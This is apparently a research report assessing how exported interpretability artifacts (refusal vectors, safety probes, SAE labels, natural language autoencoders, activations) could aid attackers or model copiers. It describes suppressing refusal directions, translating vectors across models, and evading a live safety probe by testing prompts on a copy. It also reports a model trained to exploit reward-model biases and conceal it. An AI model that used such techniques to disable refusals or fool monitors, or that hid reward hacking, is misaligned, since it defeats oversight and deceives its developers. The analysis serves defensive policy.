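The best-known safety-relevant vector comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each of several open-weight chat models, they computed the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests in a standard benchmark. Suppressing this one direction largely disabled refusal, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

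Later researchers have qualified the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two papers from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for refusing from one for recognising harm, and found that a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

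*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds and those made because a request was unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, but steering along them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The results of removing directions were more complicated, because other components of refusal remained. The paper explains that the different kinds of refusal share a core set of features, while further features shape the style of each.

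Bonás and colleagues point out that a model with access to software tools may refuse a request in its text and still make the harmful tool call, so they computed their vectors from unsafe tool calls.

These findings suggest that a refusal vector is a poor summary of a model's safety training, though it may still be an effective way to steer the model. If anything, keeping any particular vector secret is less useful, because an attacker who can steer the model has many others to choose from.

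### What the attacker can already do

An exported steering vector or probe is close to useless on its own to an attacker who is an ordinary customer of a closed model. Steering changes an activation partway through the computation, which runs on the developer's computers, so the customer cannot add the vector there. The customer also cannot calculate a probe's score for a prompt, because that requires the activation too.

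Someone who has stolen the weights can use an exported refusal vector but hardly needs it. Computing one takes a few hundred example requests and a short run of the model, which anyone able to run a stolen frontier model can do. Open-source software for serving steered models is also available. EasySteer (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) comes with ready-made vectors for eight areas of behaviour, including refusal. Applying a vector at every layer reduced a small model's throughput by only 7 to 12 per cent when the model handled requests in batches.

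Some vectors would be harder for a thief to recreate. Computing a difference of means requires examples of both good and bad responses, and a well-behaved model may produce few bad ones. In one of Bonás and colleagues' validation sets, Qwen3.5 9B made an unsafe tool call in only 2 of 2,560 responses. But they also found that a vector with labels from a compressed copy's responses could work about as well as one based on the original model's own responses. A shortage of bad examples may therefore slow a thief down but not offer much lasting protection.

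An exported refusal vector would be much more valuable to an attacker if the developer let customers steer the model themselves. If the interface accepted any vector but never returned activations, an attacker could use the exported vector but couldn't compute one. Guessing one wouldn't work either, since random directions changed the rate of unsafe tool calls by at most 1.6 percentage points in Bonás and colleagues' larger models.

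EasySteer shows that an interface where users supply their own steering vectors is feasible, but it is hard to find a developer that offers one for a closed frontier model. Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude demonstration let people talk to a steered model, but Anthropic chose the steering. A developer that offered such an interface could keep control of the steering by accepting only approved vectors.

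Researchers who can both record and alter activations, as in Pour Demain's enclave design, can compute any vectors they want inside the enclave. Withholding existing vectors from them therefore adds no protection, so the controls have to cover what they run and what they export.

Each feature's direction in a labelled SAE can also serve as a steering vector. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) found that well-chosen features steered almost as well as a fine-tuning baseline. Withholding a refusal vector would make little sense if a dictionary from the same layer were released with its refusal features labelled.

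### Moving vectors between models

An attacker might also compute a vector in an open-weight model and try to convert it for use in a closed one. Since the two models' activations have different coordinates, the vector needs translating. The usual method runs models A and B on the same texts and fits a linear map M:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

A steering vector is a difference between activations, so the constant b cancels and the translated vector is Mv_A. Translating a probe uses a map N fitted in the opposite direction, from B to A. Model A's probe scores a translated activation as w_A·(N h_B), which equals (Nᵀw_A)·h_B, so the probe for B is Nᵀw_A.

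Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, tested this on two sizes of the same model. Bonás and colleagues tried larger models, and Sadeghi and Becker tried models from different families. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, used a small neural network that can estimate one layer of a model from several layers of another.

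| Study | Models | Shared texts used to fit the map | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bello and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 10 million tokens, or a mixture that included chat logs | A translated refusal vector had about the same effect as the model's own, in both directions |
| Bonás and colleagues | Qwen3.5 9B to 27B, Ministral 3 8B to 14B, Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 1,024 harmless inputs | Unsafe tool calls rose by 76, 4 and 28 percentage points; with the sign reversed, they fell by 8 points in Ministral and 35 in Llama |
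| Sadeghi and Becker | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, in every pairing | 12,800 neutral texts | Probes kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance performance; steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of their effect |
| Sudakov and colleagues | 42 ordered pairs of seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters | About 1,000 conversations | Translated probes for detecting false answers had an average AUROC of 0.66 to 0.69 |

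Translation clearly works to some extent, but the success rates are less reliable than they look. Bello and colleagues' refusal test used 15 responses at each steering strength, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. In Bonás and colleagues' experiments, vectors computed directly in the larger models raised unsafe calls by 1, 7 and 77 points. The translated vector did far better than the direct one in Qwen and far worse in Llama, though the strengths were not always the same. In Llama, a control vector built from shuffled labels raised unsafe calls by 47 points, more than the translated vector did, so the translated vector's effect can't be due only to the information about unsafe behaviour in the labels. The measured fall of 35 points also depended on the judge, and it ranged from 12 to 39 points with other judges.

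Transfer has also worked for simpler properties. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took vectors that change the language of a reply and moved them from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. It also moved a probe between two very small Pythia models with little loss of accuracy. However, Bello and colleagues mention concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues that had mixed or negative results with linear maps. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) found that replacing a model's activations with translated ones made its answers worse, even though the map fitted well. That experiment covered only one pair of small models and replaced whole activations, which is much more disruptive than adding a steering vector.

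None of these methods works through a closed interface. Bonás and colleagues and Sudakov and colleagues both state that their methods require access to the internals of the model that receives the vector. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes a method that needs no recorded activations, and uses it to steer Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B versions. But the method builds its map from the two models' unembedding matrices, which are weights. The attack by Carlini and colleagues wouldn't supply a usable unembedding matrix for a closed model, because it recovers W_U only up to an unknown change of coordinates.

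If a research team publishes a closed model's activations on a thousand harmless public texts, a recipient could run an open-weight model on the same texts and fit a map from its activations to the closed model's. The recipient could then compute a refusal vector in the open model and use the map to translate it. Withholding the closed model's refusal vector therefore doesn't reliably keep it secret once activations from the same layer are public. The recipient would still have no way to add the vector to the closed model's activations.

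Translating a vector from the closed model to an open one is even less useful to an attacker, since anyone with the open model can compute a better vector directly.

### A probe that guards a live system

An exported vector is most likely to help an ordinary customer if it is a probe that the developer uses as a safeguard. Such a probe scores the model's activations during a conversation and blocks or flags the request if the score passes a threshold. It adds little computation because the model has already produced the activations.

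An attacker who had the probe and could translate it to an open-weight model could test prompts in private and send the real system only those that seemed likely to pass. Without the probe, the attacker would have to test prompts on the real system, where repeated failures might attract the developer's attention. If the closed model is a further-trained version of an open-weight model, the probe might work on the open-weight model without translation.

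Sadeghi and Becker's results make this more plausible, since probes survived translation better than steering vectors in 11 of 12 comparisons. But their tests used ordinary text. A prompt written to fool an approximate copy of a probe might not fool the original, and none of these studies tested that. Sudakov and colleagues got lower scores for a harder property, which also suggests that some translated probes would be poor guides.

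An attacker without the developer's probe could train one on the open model, using public examples of harmful and harmless requests. The developer's file would also show which layer the probe uses, the category of request it is meant to catch and, if it includes the threshold, how high a prompt can score before the system reacts. A developer who learned that a probe had leaked could replace it fairly easily, but would need different data or another layer, because retraining on the same examples at the same layer would produce nearly the same vector.

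### Whether to withhold safety-relevant vectors

The best argument for withholding these vectors is that outsiders lose little. Without the model's activations, a vector is hard to use for either attacks or research. Much of what outsiders could study is how vectors relate to one another, as in the comparison of 11 refusal directions, and a table of cosine similarities would be enough for that. Publication is also permanent, while access to the model may change. If the developer added a steering interface in two years, attackers would already have the refusal vector. The developer can't release a harmless version instead, because the vector that made Llama 3.1 70B safer in Bonás and colleagues' tests made it more dangerous with the sign reversed.

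One counterargument is that keeping a refusal vector secret also achieves little. Almost anyone who could apply a refusal vector could compute one, and ready-made examples for open-weight models are already public. If a future interface let customers submit arbitrary vectors, the developer would have to defend it against vectors translated from open models and vectors found by trial and error, so withholding one vector wouldn't make the interface safe. Publication also has some scientific value that a table of cosines can't replace, because an assessor inside the company can load the published vector and check whether it does what the paper claims.

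For refusal vectors, the reply seems the stronger of the two as long as customers can't steer the model. It is much weaker for a probe the developer is using as a safeguard, because the attacker who might benefit is an ordinary customer, and the developer can let outsiders check the method by publishing a similar probe that it doesn't rely on. For vectors built from examples that are expensive or dangerous to collect, the strength of the reply is somewhere in between, because they would save a thief more work than a refusal vector would, but the thief would still have to steal the weights first.

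## Feature labels and example texts as maps of knowledge and training data

Probes and steering vectors are of little use to someone who can't run the model, but anyone can read a feature label. A list of labels might reveal what a model knows, what its developer trained it on, or which dangerous subjects it represents. How much it reveals depends on how accurate the labels are and which texts the researchers used to write them.

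### How researchers label features

An SAE's features are numbered but unlabeled after training. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) describes a widely used way to label them. A researcher runs the model and the SAE over a large body of text (10 million tokens from the web in this paper) and records where each feature is active. A language model then reads some of the passages that activate a feature and writes a label. The paper used Llama 3.1 70B and 40 passages of 32 tokens per feature, with the activating words marked. To score the label, another language model reads it with a mix of passages and predicts which ones activate the feature.

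Paulo and colleagues estimate that a million labels would cost $200. Scoring labels can cost much more than writing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $5 to label 540 features and $45 to score the labels. This difference gives researchers a reason to release labels they haven't tested.

Scores such as the 90 per cent accuracy in Korznikov and colleagues' tests are less impressive than they look. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of SAE tests, scores each label on 14 passages: the two that activate the feature most, two more picked with a preference for strong activations, and ten picked at random. A typical feature is active in less than 0.01 per cent of passages, according to Paulo and colleagues, so the random ones will almost never activate it. A judge that predicted no activation for every passage would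 therefore score about 71 per cent.

Labels are also a poor substitute for the SAE's encoder when an outsider wants to know which features a new text activates, because a typical feature activates so rarely. Among a million ordinary passages, fewer than 100 would activate it. If a judge working from the label wrongly picked out only 1 per cent of the others, it would produce about 10,000 false positives.

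Many labelling errors come from the choice of examples. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest activations tend to be too narrow, while labels based on examples from the whole activation range can be too broad to mean much. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes a similar complaint about the well-known "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the Anthropic paper that described the feature, acknowledges that it also activates weakly on other landmarks, but argues that the strongest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour.

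Other features respond to several unrelated patterns, and *SAGE* (2025) points out that a label written in one pass, without testing, can miss some of them. A few are easier to describe by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a language model writes new texts from the label and the researchers check whether they activate the feature, which is a more demanding test than prediction.

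A good score doesn't prove that the model has learned the concept either. Gerasimov and colleagues found that labels can score well even for a model with random weights, which still responds differently to different words.

### What each export discloses without the model

A file of labels alone is a rough list of subjects that the model represents at one layer. It doesn't reveal the hidden dimension, because the researcher chooses how many features the SAE has. Any model trained on a broad sample of the web would represent most of these subjects. A competitor might learn more from unusual labels, such as one that describes an unreleased product or a format the developer uses in training. A reviewer can find these by reading or searching the file.

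Adding example texts lets a reader check the labels and correct the bad ones. With enough examples, the reader could also train a text classifier to imitate a feature, which should work better than using a ten-word label. The export then includes the passages, so it is only as safe to publish as the texts the researchers used.

Adding directions to the labels gives the reader a searchable library of steering vectors and shows how the model arranges its concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that features with similar directions usually have related meanings. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, also in San Francisco, are close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, while those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away. Deleting a sensitive feature's label therefore doesn't hide the feature if its direction stays in the file, because a reader can guess its meaning from its neighbours.

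Ordinary lists of example texts and activation values contain too few values for a reader to rebuild the model's activations, even with the SAE's decoder. An SAE with 131,072 features and 40 examples of each has about 5 million examples. Paulo and colleagues' SAEs had up to 60 active features per token, so 10 million tokens produce up to 600 million feature activations. If each example shows one of them, the lists contain roughly 1 per cent. But a complete table of feature values for a public corpus would let a reader with the decoder rebuild the activations with slight error, so reviewers should treat the table and decoder together as a file of activations.

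### Where the example texts come from

Example texts come from whatever corpus the researchers ran the model on, which need not overlap with the model's training data. Templeton and colleagues used The Pile and Common Crawl, two standard research collections, instead of Anthropic's internal training data. *DLM-Scope* (2026), which labels features in a diffusion language model, used 5 million tokens from Common Pile, a public collection. A model produces activations for any text, so finding a passage among the examples is not evidence that the model trained on it.

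Public text can't always activate every feature. Paulo and colleagues tested an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with about 131,000 features and found that 15 per cent were never active in their web sample. This fell to 1 per cent with text closer to the SAE's training data. A smaller SAE for the same model had fewer rarely active features, which suggests that larger SAEs learn more features specific to their training data.

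If a developer trained a closed model's SAE on internal text, some features may stay inactive on all public text. The obvious way for a researcher to label them is to look for examples in the internal text, but the example lists would then contain real excerpts from private data. Leaving those features unlabelled would avoid this with little loss.

### Concept frequency and training data

A dictionary without example texts could still reflect what a developer trained the model on, because common concepts are more likely to have their own features. Templeton and colleagues measured this with three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data, and checked whether each SAE had a feature for it.

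The chance of finding a feature for a concept rose with the concept's frequency. It passed 50 per cent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of features that were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the SAE | Features in use | Approximate frequency for a 50% chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | Once per million tokens |
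| 4 million | 2.7 million | Once per 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | Once per 12 million tokens |

The counts are imperfect, since a search for the element lead also finds the verb, but the pattern held in all four categories.

The absence of a feature is much weaker evidence. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs in the largest SAE. The model can also represent a concept by combining more general features. The researchers suggest that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City.

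If a concept has its own feature, it was probably fairly common in the text used to train the SAE. It is harder to tell whether it was also common in the model's training data. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on a mixture very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's pretraining data, so they couldn't tell which of the two frequencies mattered. The dictionary of an SAE trained on a public corpus would partly reflect that corpus.

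Even in the best case, the inference is coarse. If a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and the SAE's text had the same mixture as the model's training data, something mentioned once per 12 million tokens would appear more than 800,000 times in that data. A dictionary of this size might show that the training data covered a subject well, but not whether it included a particular book. Asking the model questions would usually be an easier way to find out whether the data covered the subject well.

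An experiment with planted documents gives more direct evidence that an SAE's training text matters. Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, which are models that score answers during training. In the documents, the study found 52 biases that all reward models share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and hide it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that earlier auditing agents (AI systems that investigate another model) could find the cause of this behavior with an SAE whose training text included the documents, but not with one whose training text left them out. In the paper's own tests, an SAE trained on generic text had features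 for individual biases, such as the chocolate one, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias. An SAE trained on public text is therefore less likely to expose unusual material in a developer's private data.

### Features for hazardous subjects

Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for the production of biological weapons. The feature's label shows that the model represents the subject, which is unsurprising for a model trained on a broad range of text. Templeton and colleagues say the same about safety-relevant features in general, and warn that a model can represent something without being able or likely to do it.

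Labels for dangerous subjects usually name only a broad topic. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) describes a search of Neuronpedia's labels for features related to biosecurity and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity results had labels about cyber threats, digital security and encryption. These labels were specific enough to choose features for suppressing the subject without specialist data, but they contain no technical knowledge.

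A feature's direction might reveal more if it located a particular piece of knowledge inside the model. Experiments on unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model, offer some evidence on this. Most use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the set, reports that its creators withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Models scored about as well on those as on the public biology questions, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable proxy for the withheld ones.

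In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove this knowledge from two small Gemma models. To exclude lucky guesses, they used only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. One feature they studied was active on text about evolution, natural selection and adaptation, including a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect on the answer. The model switched to a wrong answer only when they set the feature to a large negative value wherever it was active, and it still answered correctly for five of the 24 orders.

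If the feature had contained the fact, setting it to zero should have removed the answer. Other features might carry the same information, but then no single feature locates it. Farrell and colleagues also tried keeping the encoder, which detects the subject, while replacing the decoder directions with random ones. This made unlearning much less effective in Gemma 2 2B but not in the older Gemma 2B. In the older model, the SAE may therefore have served mainly to detect biology, and almost any strong disturbance may have been enough to spoil the answer.

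Farrell and colleagues' method damaged unrelated multiple-choice answers more than an existing fine-tuning method did, but it damaged the prediction of web text less. Newer methods are better. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that a modified version preserves harmless knowledge better than both. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects activations away from the unwanted subject without using an SAE. It lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1 to 26.5 per cent, where guessing would give 25, while its score on a general test fell by less than one point. So a direction can be precise enough to suppress a whole subject. But apart from fine-tuning, these methods leave the weights unchanged, and Farrell and colleagues note that the original knowledge is still there.

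The exported label and direction of a hazardous feature therefore show where the model represents a subject, but the details remain in weights that the recipient doesn't have. The example texts deserve more attention. The evolution feature reached 10.9 on the WMDP biology data but only 2.6 on ordinary web text, so a researcher who wants clear examples of a hazardous feature has good reason to use hazardous text. If that text came from a restricted collection or an evaluator's secret test questions, exporting the examples would disclose it directly.

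### Natural language autoencoders

A feature label summarises many passages, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describes a single activation in a few short paragraphs. An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token's embedding and writes an explanation z. The activation reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one h came from, reads z and produces an estimate ĥ of h.

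Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude, so that the explanations would be readable. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for explanations that let the reconstructor make a better estimate, while training the reconstructor to predict activations from those explanations. The score is the fraction of variance explained, as in the SAE tests:

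FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many tokens. The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 for the finished NLAs. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, an independent replication on a Qwen model, reports 0.70 using a fifth as much data as Anthropic, which had reached 0.75.

A score of 0.7 means that the typical error is about 55 per cent of an activation's typical distance from the average (√0.3 ≈ 0.55). That error is too large to solve for weight matrices, but the score still represents a lot to preserve in fewer than 500 tokens of text. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a text of that length can hold at most about 1 kilobyte, compared with 8 kilobytes for one activation from a model with d = 4,096. The activation's length is missing because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scaled every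 activation to length one.

A recipient can't turn explanations back into activations without the reconstructor. The reconstructor contains much of the original model with some further training, and the verbaliser is a modified copy of the whole model, so for a closed model both need the same protection as the weights. To train a substitute reconstructor, a recipient would need matching pairs of explanations and activations, and those activations would already be more informative than anything the substitute could rebuild.

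An exported explanation could contain a hidden code that only the reconstructor can read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the explanations' ordinary meaning. Export reviewers could have every explanation paraphrased first, which should disrupt most hidden codes while losing little information.

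Explanations sometimes quote the input text, so simply reading explanations of users' conversations could reveal private material. The explanations also contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a source that the passage didn't mention. Its claims were more reliable when they described general themes or recurred at several tokens.

NLAs can reveal more about training data than SAEs do. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to the model trained on the invented Oxford documents, its explanations sometimes named the study, even for general questions. The text used to train the NLA didn't include those documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the model, so it already contained knowledge of them. In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The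 NLA's explanations suggested that the model took the user for a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language.

In both cases Anthropic could check the explanations against the training data. An outsider who read only the exported text might suspect that the data included an Oxford study, but NLA explanations contain many made-up details, and the outsider would have trouble telling whether this was one of them.

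## Whether artifacts make a closed model easier to copy

An artifact that can't be used to work out any of a closed model's weights might still make distillation easier, which means training another model to imitate the closed one. Competitors can already collect large amounts of text from closed models through ordinary accounts, so an exported artifact matters only as far as it adds to what they can get that way.

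### Training a student on text, logits or hidden states

In distillation, researchers call the original model the teacher and the imitation the student. The simplest method is to collect the teacher's answers and train the student on them like any other text. If t_i is the token at position i and p_S gives the student's probabilities, the loss is

L_text = −(1/n) Σ_i log p_S(t_i | earlier tokens)

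The loss falls as the student gives higher probabilities to the tokens the teacher wrote. The student can have any architecture and vocabulary.

A copier who has the teacher's logits also knows how likely every other token was at each position. The student then learns to match the whole distribution p_T:

L_logits = (τ²/n) Σ_i Σ_x p_T,i(x) log( p_T,i(x) / p_S,i(x) )

The inner sum runs over the vocabulary and is zero when the two distributions are identical. Both models' logits are first divided by a temperature τ. A τ above 1 gives unlikely tokens more influence, and the factor τ² keeps the division from shrinking the training updates.

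A third loss compares hidden states, meaning the activations inside the two models. The student is usually narrower than the teacher, so its vectors need a learned projection A to bring them to the teacher's length:

L_hidden = average of ‖ h_T/‖h_T‖ − A h_S/‖A h_S‖ ‖²

*A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training* (Guigon, Dixon and Sander, 2026) used a teacher with a hidden dimension of 2,560 and students with hidden dimensions of 640 and 1,152. Training adjusts A together with the student's weights, and A can be discarded afterward. The study scaled the vectors to length one because activations in the deeper teacher grow larger than a shallow student can easily match. Developers often use a weighted sum of the three losses.

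FitNets introduced hidden-state matching for image models in 2015, and TinyBERT and MiniLM adapted it in 2020 for encoders, which analyse text instead of generating it. Some developers of small encoders still use it. *GoiBERT* (2026), for example, describes a compact Vietnamese model whose 384-number hidden states are projected to match a teacher's 768-number states.

The developer also has to decide which teacher layer each student layer should imitate. *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that different ways of pairing the layers worked about equally well, so withholding the layers that seem most important might not make the rest much less useful to a copier.

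### How much information each token carries

Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096. The table compares the size of each signal at one position in a text, using 16 bits per number.

| Signal | Size |
|---|---|
| One sampled token | At most 17 bits |
| The 128 largest logits, with their token numbers | About 4,200 bits |
| One hidden state | 65,536 bits |
| All 128,256 logits | About 2.05 million bits |

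By this measure, a hidden state carries nearly 3,900 times as many bits as a token. The true ratio is higher, because a token carries 17 bits only if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. Guigon and colleagues' teacher had an average prediction error of about 3.5 bits per token on web text, and a token sampled from a model like that would carry roughly as much.

But most of those 65,536 bits are of little use to a student. The text and the teacher's weights together determine the hidden state. The copier already has the text, so the vector adds only information about the weights, and much of that information repeats across passages. A recording of 10 billion tokens at one layer would take up about 82 terabytes, but it can't reveal more about an 8-billion-parameter model than its 16 gigabytes of weights do. The last few bits of each number are also mostly rounding error, and a smaller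 student can't store much of the detail in the rest.

A student can learn from logits even when most of them are discarded. Guigon and colleagues kept only the 128 largest at each position, which they describe as common industry practice. They cite earlier work in which the number kept made little difference. With Llama's vocabulary, keeping 128 would discard 99.9 per cent of the values.

The full set of logits is about 31 times as large as the final hidden state but carries about the same information. Since z = W_U h, anyone who knows W_U can calculate all 128,256 logits from the 4,096 numbers in h. They can also recover h from the logits if W_U has rank d, as it normally does. W_U is the same for every token, so a copier has to learn it only once. A student that matches the full logits is therefore already using nearly all the information in the final hidden state, so any further benefit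 from matching hidden states has to come from earlier layers.

### What hidden states add in experiments

Guigon and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most careful recent comparison. Their teacher was a Gemma 3 model with 3.4 billion parameters. They trained students from random starting weights on web text, using up to 108 billion tokens for students with 123 million parameters and up to 168 billion for those with 735 million. Every method had the same computing budget. They matched the student's middle layer to the teacher's, either throughout training or only in a short first phase before ordinary logit distillation.

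The table gives the best prediction error for each method on held-out web text. Lower is better, and the teacher scored 2.397.

| Training signal | 123M student | 735M student |
|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 3.063 | 2.639 |
| Text and logits | 3.005 | 2.609 |
| Text, logits and hidden states together | 3.005 | 2.608 |
| Hidden states first, then text and logits | 3.000 | 2.607 |

Training on logits reduced the error by 0.058 for the smaller student and 0.030 for the larger one. Adding hidden states reduced it by at most another 0.005 and 0.002. The small gain from starting with hidden states appeared at every setting tested, but it was largest where logit distillation worked badly. The researchers could not do enough repeated runs to test whether the gain was statistically significant. On six other benchmarks, no method was consistently better than logits alone.

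Earlier studies had reported larger benefits. Guigon and colleagues suggest that many of these studies compared methods on equal numbers of tokens instead of equal computation, and tuned the logit method less carefully than the new one. Most also used encoders that had already learned useful representations. The negative result is also limited, because storage constraints restricted the experiment to one teacher layer and both students were small.

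Other recent experiments have found clearer gains. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) used Qwen3-8B as the teacher on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Students trained on both hidden states and logits scored 2 to 3 per cent higher than those trained on logits alone, and both groups beat students without a teacher by 4 to 9 per cent. But each student began as a copy of the teacher with parts removed, so it already had many of the teacher's weights.

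*DistillLens* (2026) uses the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from an earlier layer into token probabilities by applying the model's final matrix, W_U. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at several depths. Matching five intermediate layers raised the student's score from 17.56 to 21.12. A copier would need the teacher's W_U to use this method, but a file of final activations with matching logits determines W_U.

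The most striking result comes from Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Token is Worth over 1,000 Tokens*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student of Qwen2.5-3B on 20 billion tokens. It averaged 64.98 on nine benchmarks, compared with 63.17 for Qwen3-1.7B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens. (The comparison leaves out the tokens used to train the teacher.) Their method doesn't train the student's matrices directly. It calculates each one by multiplying the teacher's matrix by a smaller learned matrix:

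W_student = W_teacher W_p

The student also learns to match the teacher's activations in every layer. In a shorter experiment with Llama 3.2 3B as the teacher, this matching more than halved the time needed to reach a given prediction error. The full method was nearly 2.7 times faster than a TinyBERT-style method that matched activations but started from random weights, partly because the TinyBERT-style method processes fewer tokens per second.

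Activations can greatly speed up training if the student is built from the teacher's weights, but someone with those weights has already stolen the model. An outside copier usually trains a student from scratch, and Guigon and colleagues' results are a better guide to that case.

### What each artifact offers a copier

Bulk activations can supervise a student directly, and the experiments above tested this with open models. Final-layer activations are probably the most useful for distillation, because a copier who knows W_U can convert them into full logits. Closed models' APIs rarely provide full logits, which helped Guigon and colleagues' students far more than middle-layer activations did. The student needs to tokenize text in nearly the same way as the teacher, because the loss compares the two models position by position. Copying from text doesn't require this.

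If an activation file contains both the inputs and outputs of individual matrices, a copier can solve for those matrices, which is a greater concern than distillation. Hao and colleagues' results suggest that the recovered weights would help a student model much more than the activations would. Recovering some of a model's weights this way and building a student from them have each worked on open models, but not in the same experiment.

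The copier could use a transcoder to initialize or supervise one layer of a student, for example by putting it in place of an MLP in a student of the same width, or by training a smaller MLP to reproduce its outputs. But a student trained from scratch develops its own coordinates, in which the transcoder's directions have no meaning. The copier would have to train the rest of the student around the transcoder, or use stored activations to keep the student in the teacher's coordinates. This assessment is based on how transcoders work, because none of the experiments above used one.

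A full set of transcoders could be more useful to a copier. MLPs hold most of Llama 3.1 8B's parameters, and Hao and colleagues found that they were also more important to imitate than attention. When the researchers stopped matching MLP activations, the student's performance suffered for the rest of training, but it largely recovered when they stopped matching attention. Transcoders for every layer would therefore give the copier rough versions of the components that seem hardest to learn. The copier would still have to train the embeddings and attention, and correct the errors that build up across layers.

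A sparse autoencoder's dictionary gives a student model a feature space but no training targets. To train the student to predict the teacher's active features, the copier must know which features were active for each text. A table of feature values would supply this. With 60 active features out of 131,072, each token position needs about 2,000 bits, roughly 1/33 the size of the hidden state. Ten billion tokens would then take up 2.5 terabytes instead of 82. A file-size limit that blocks an export of raw activations could therefore allow a feature table that might work nearly as well for distillation. This too is an inference from the file's contents, not an experimental result.

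A probe or a steering vector describes only one direction, so it gives a student almost nothing to imitate. A copier who also had stored activations could calculate the probe's score for each text and train the student to predict it, but the activations themselves would be better targets. Feature labels might suggest subjects to ask the teacher about, but a copier who wants a model that is good at programming can think of programming questions without them.

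### Copying from ordinary outputs

Someone copying a closed model can collect training data from it without any interpretability artifact. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) gives the figures for each company. Later that year, Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) and Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reported larger numbers.

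| Company accused | Period | Exchanges | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | Over 150,000 | The Hacker News |
| Moonshot AI | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | The Hacker News |
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million | The Hacker News |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | Lawfare |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | The Straits Times |
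| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12 million | Exame |

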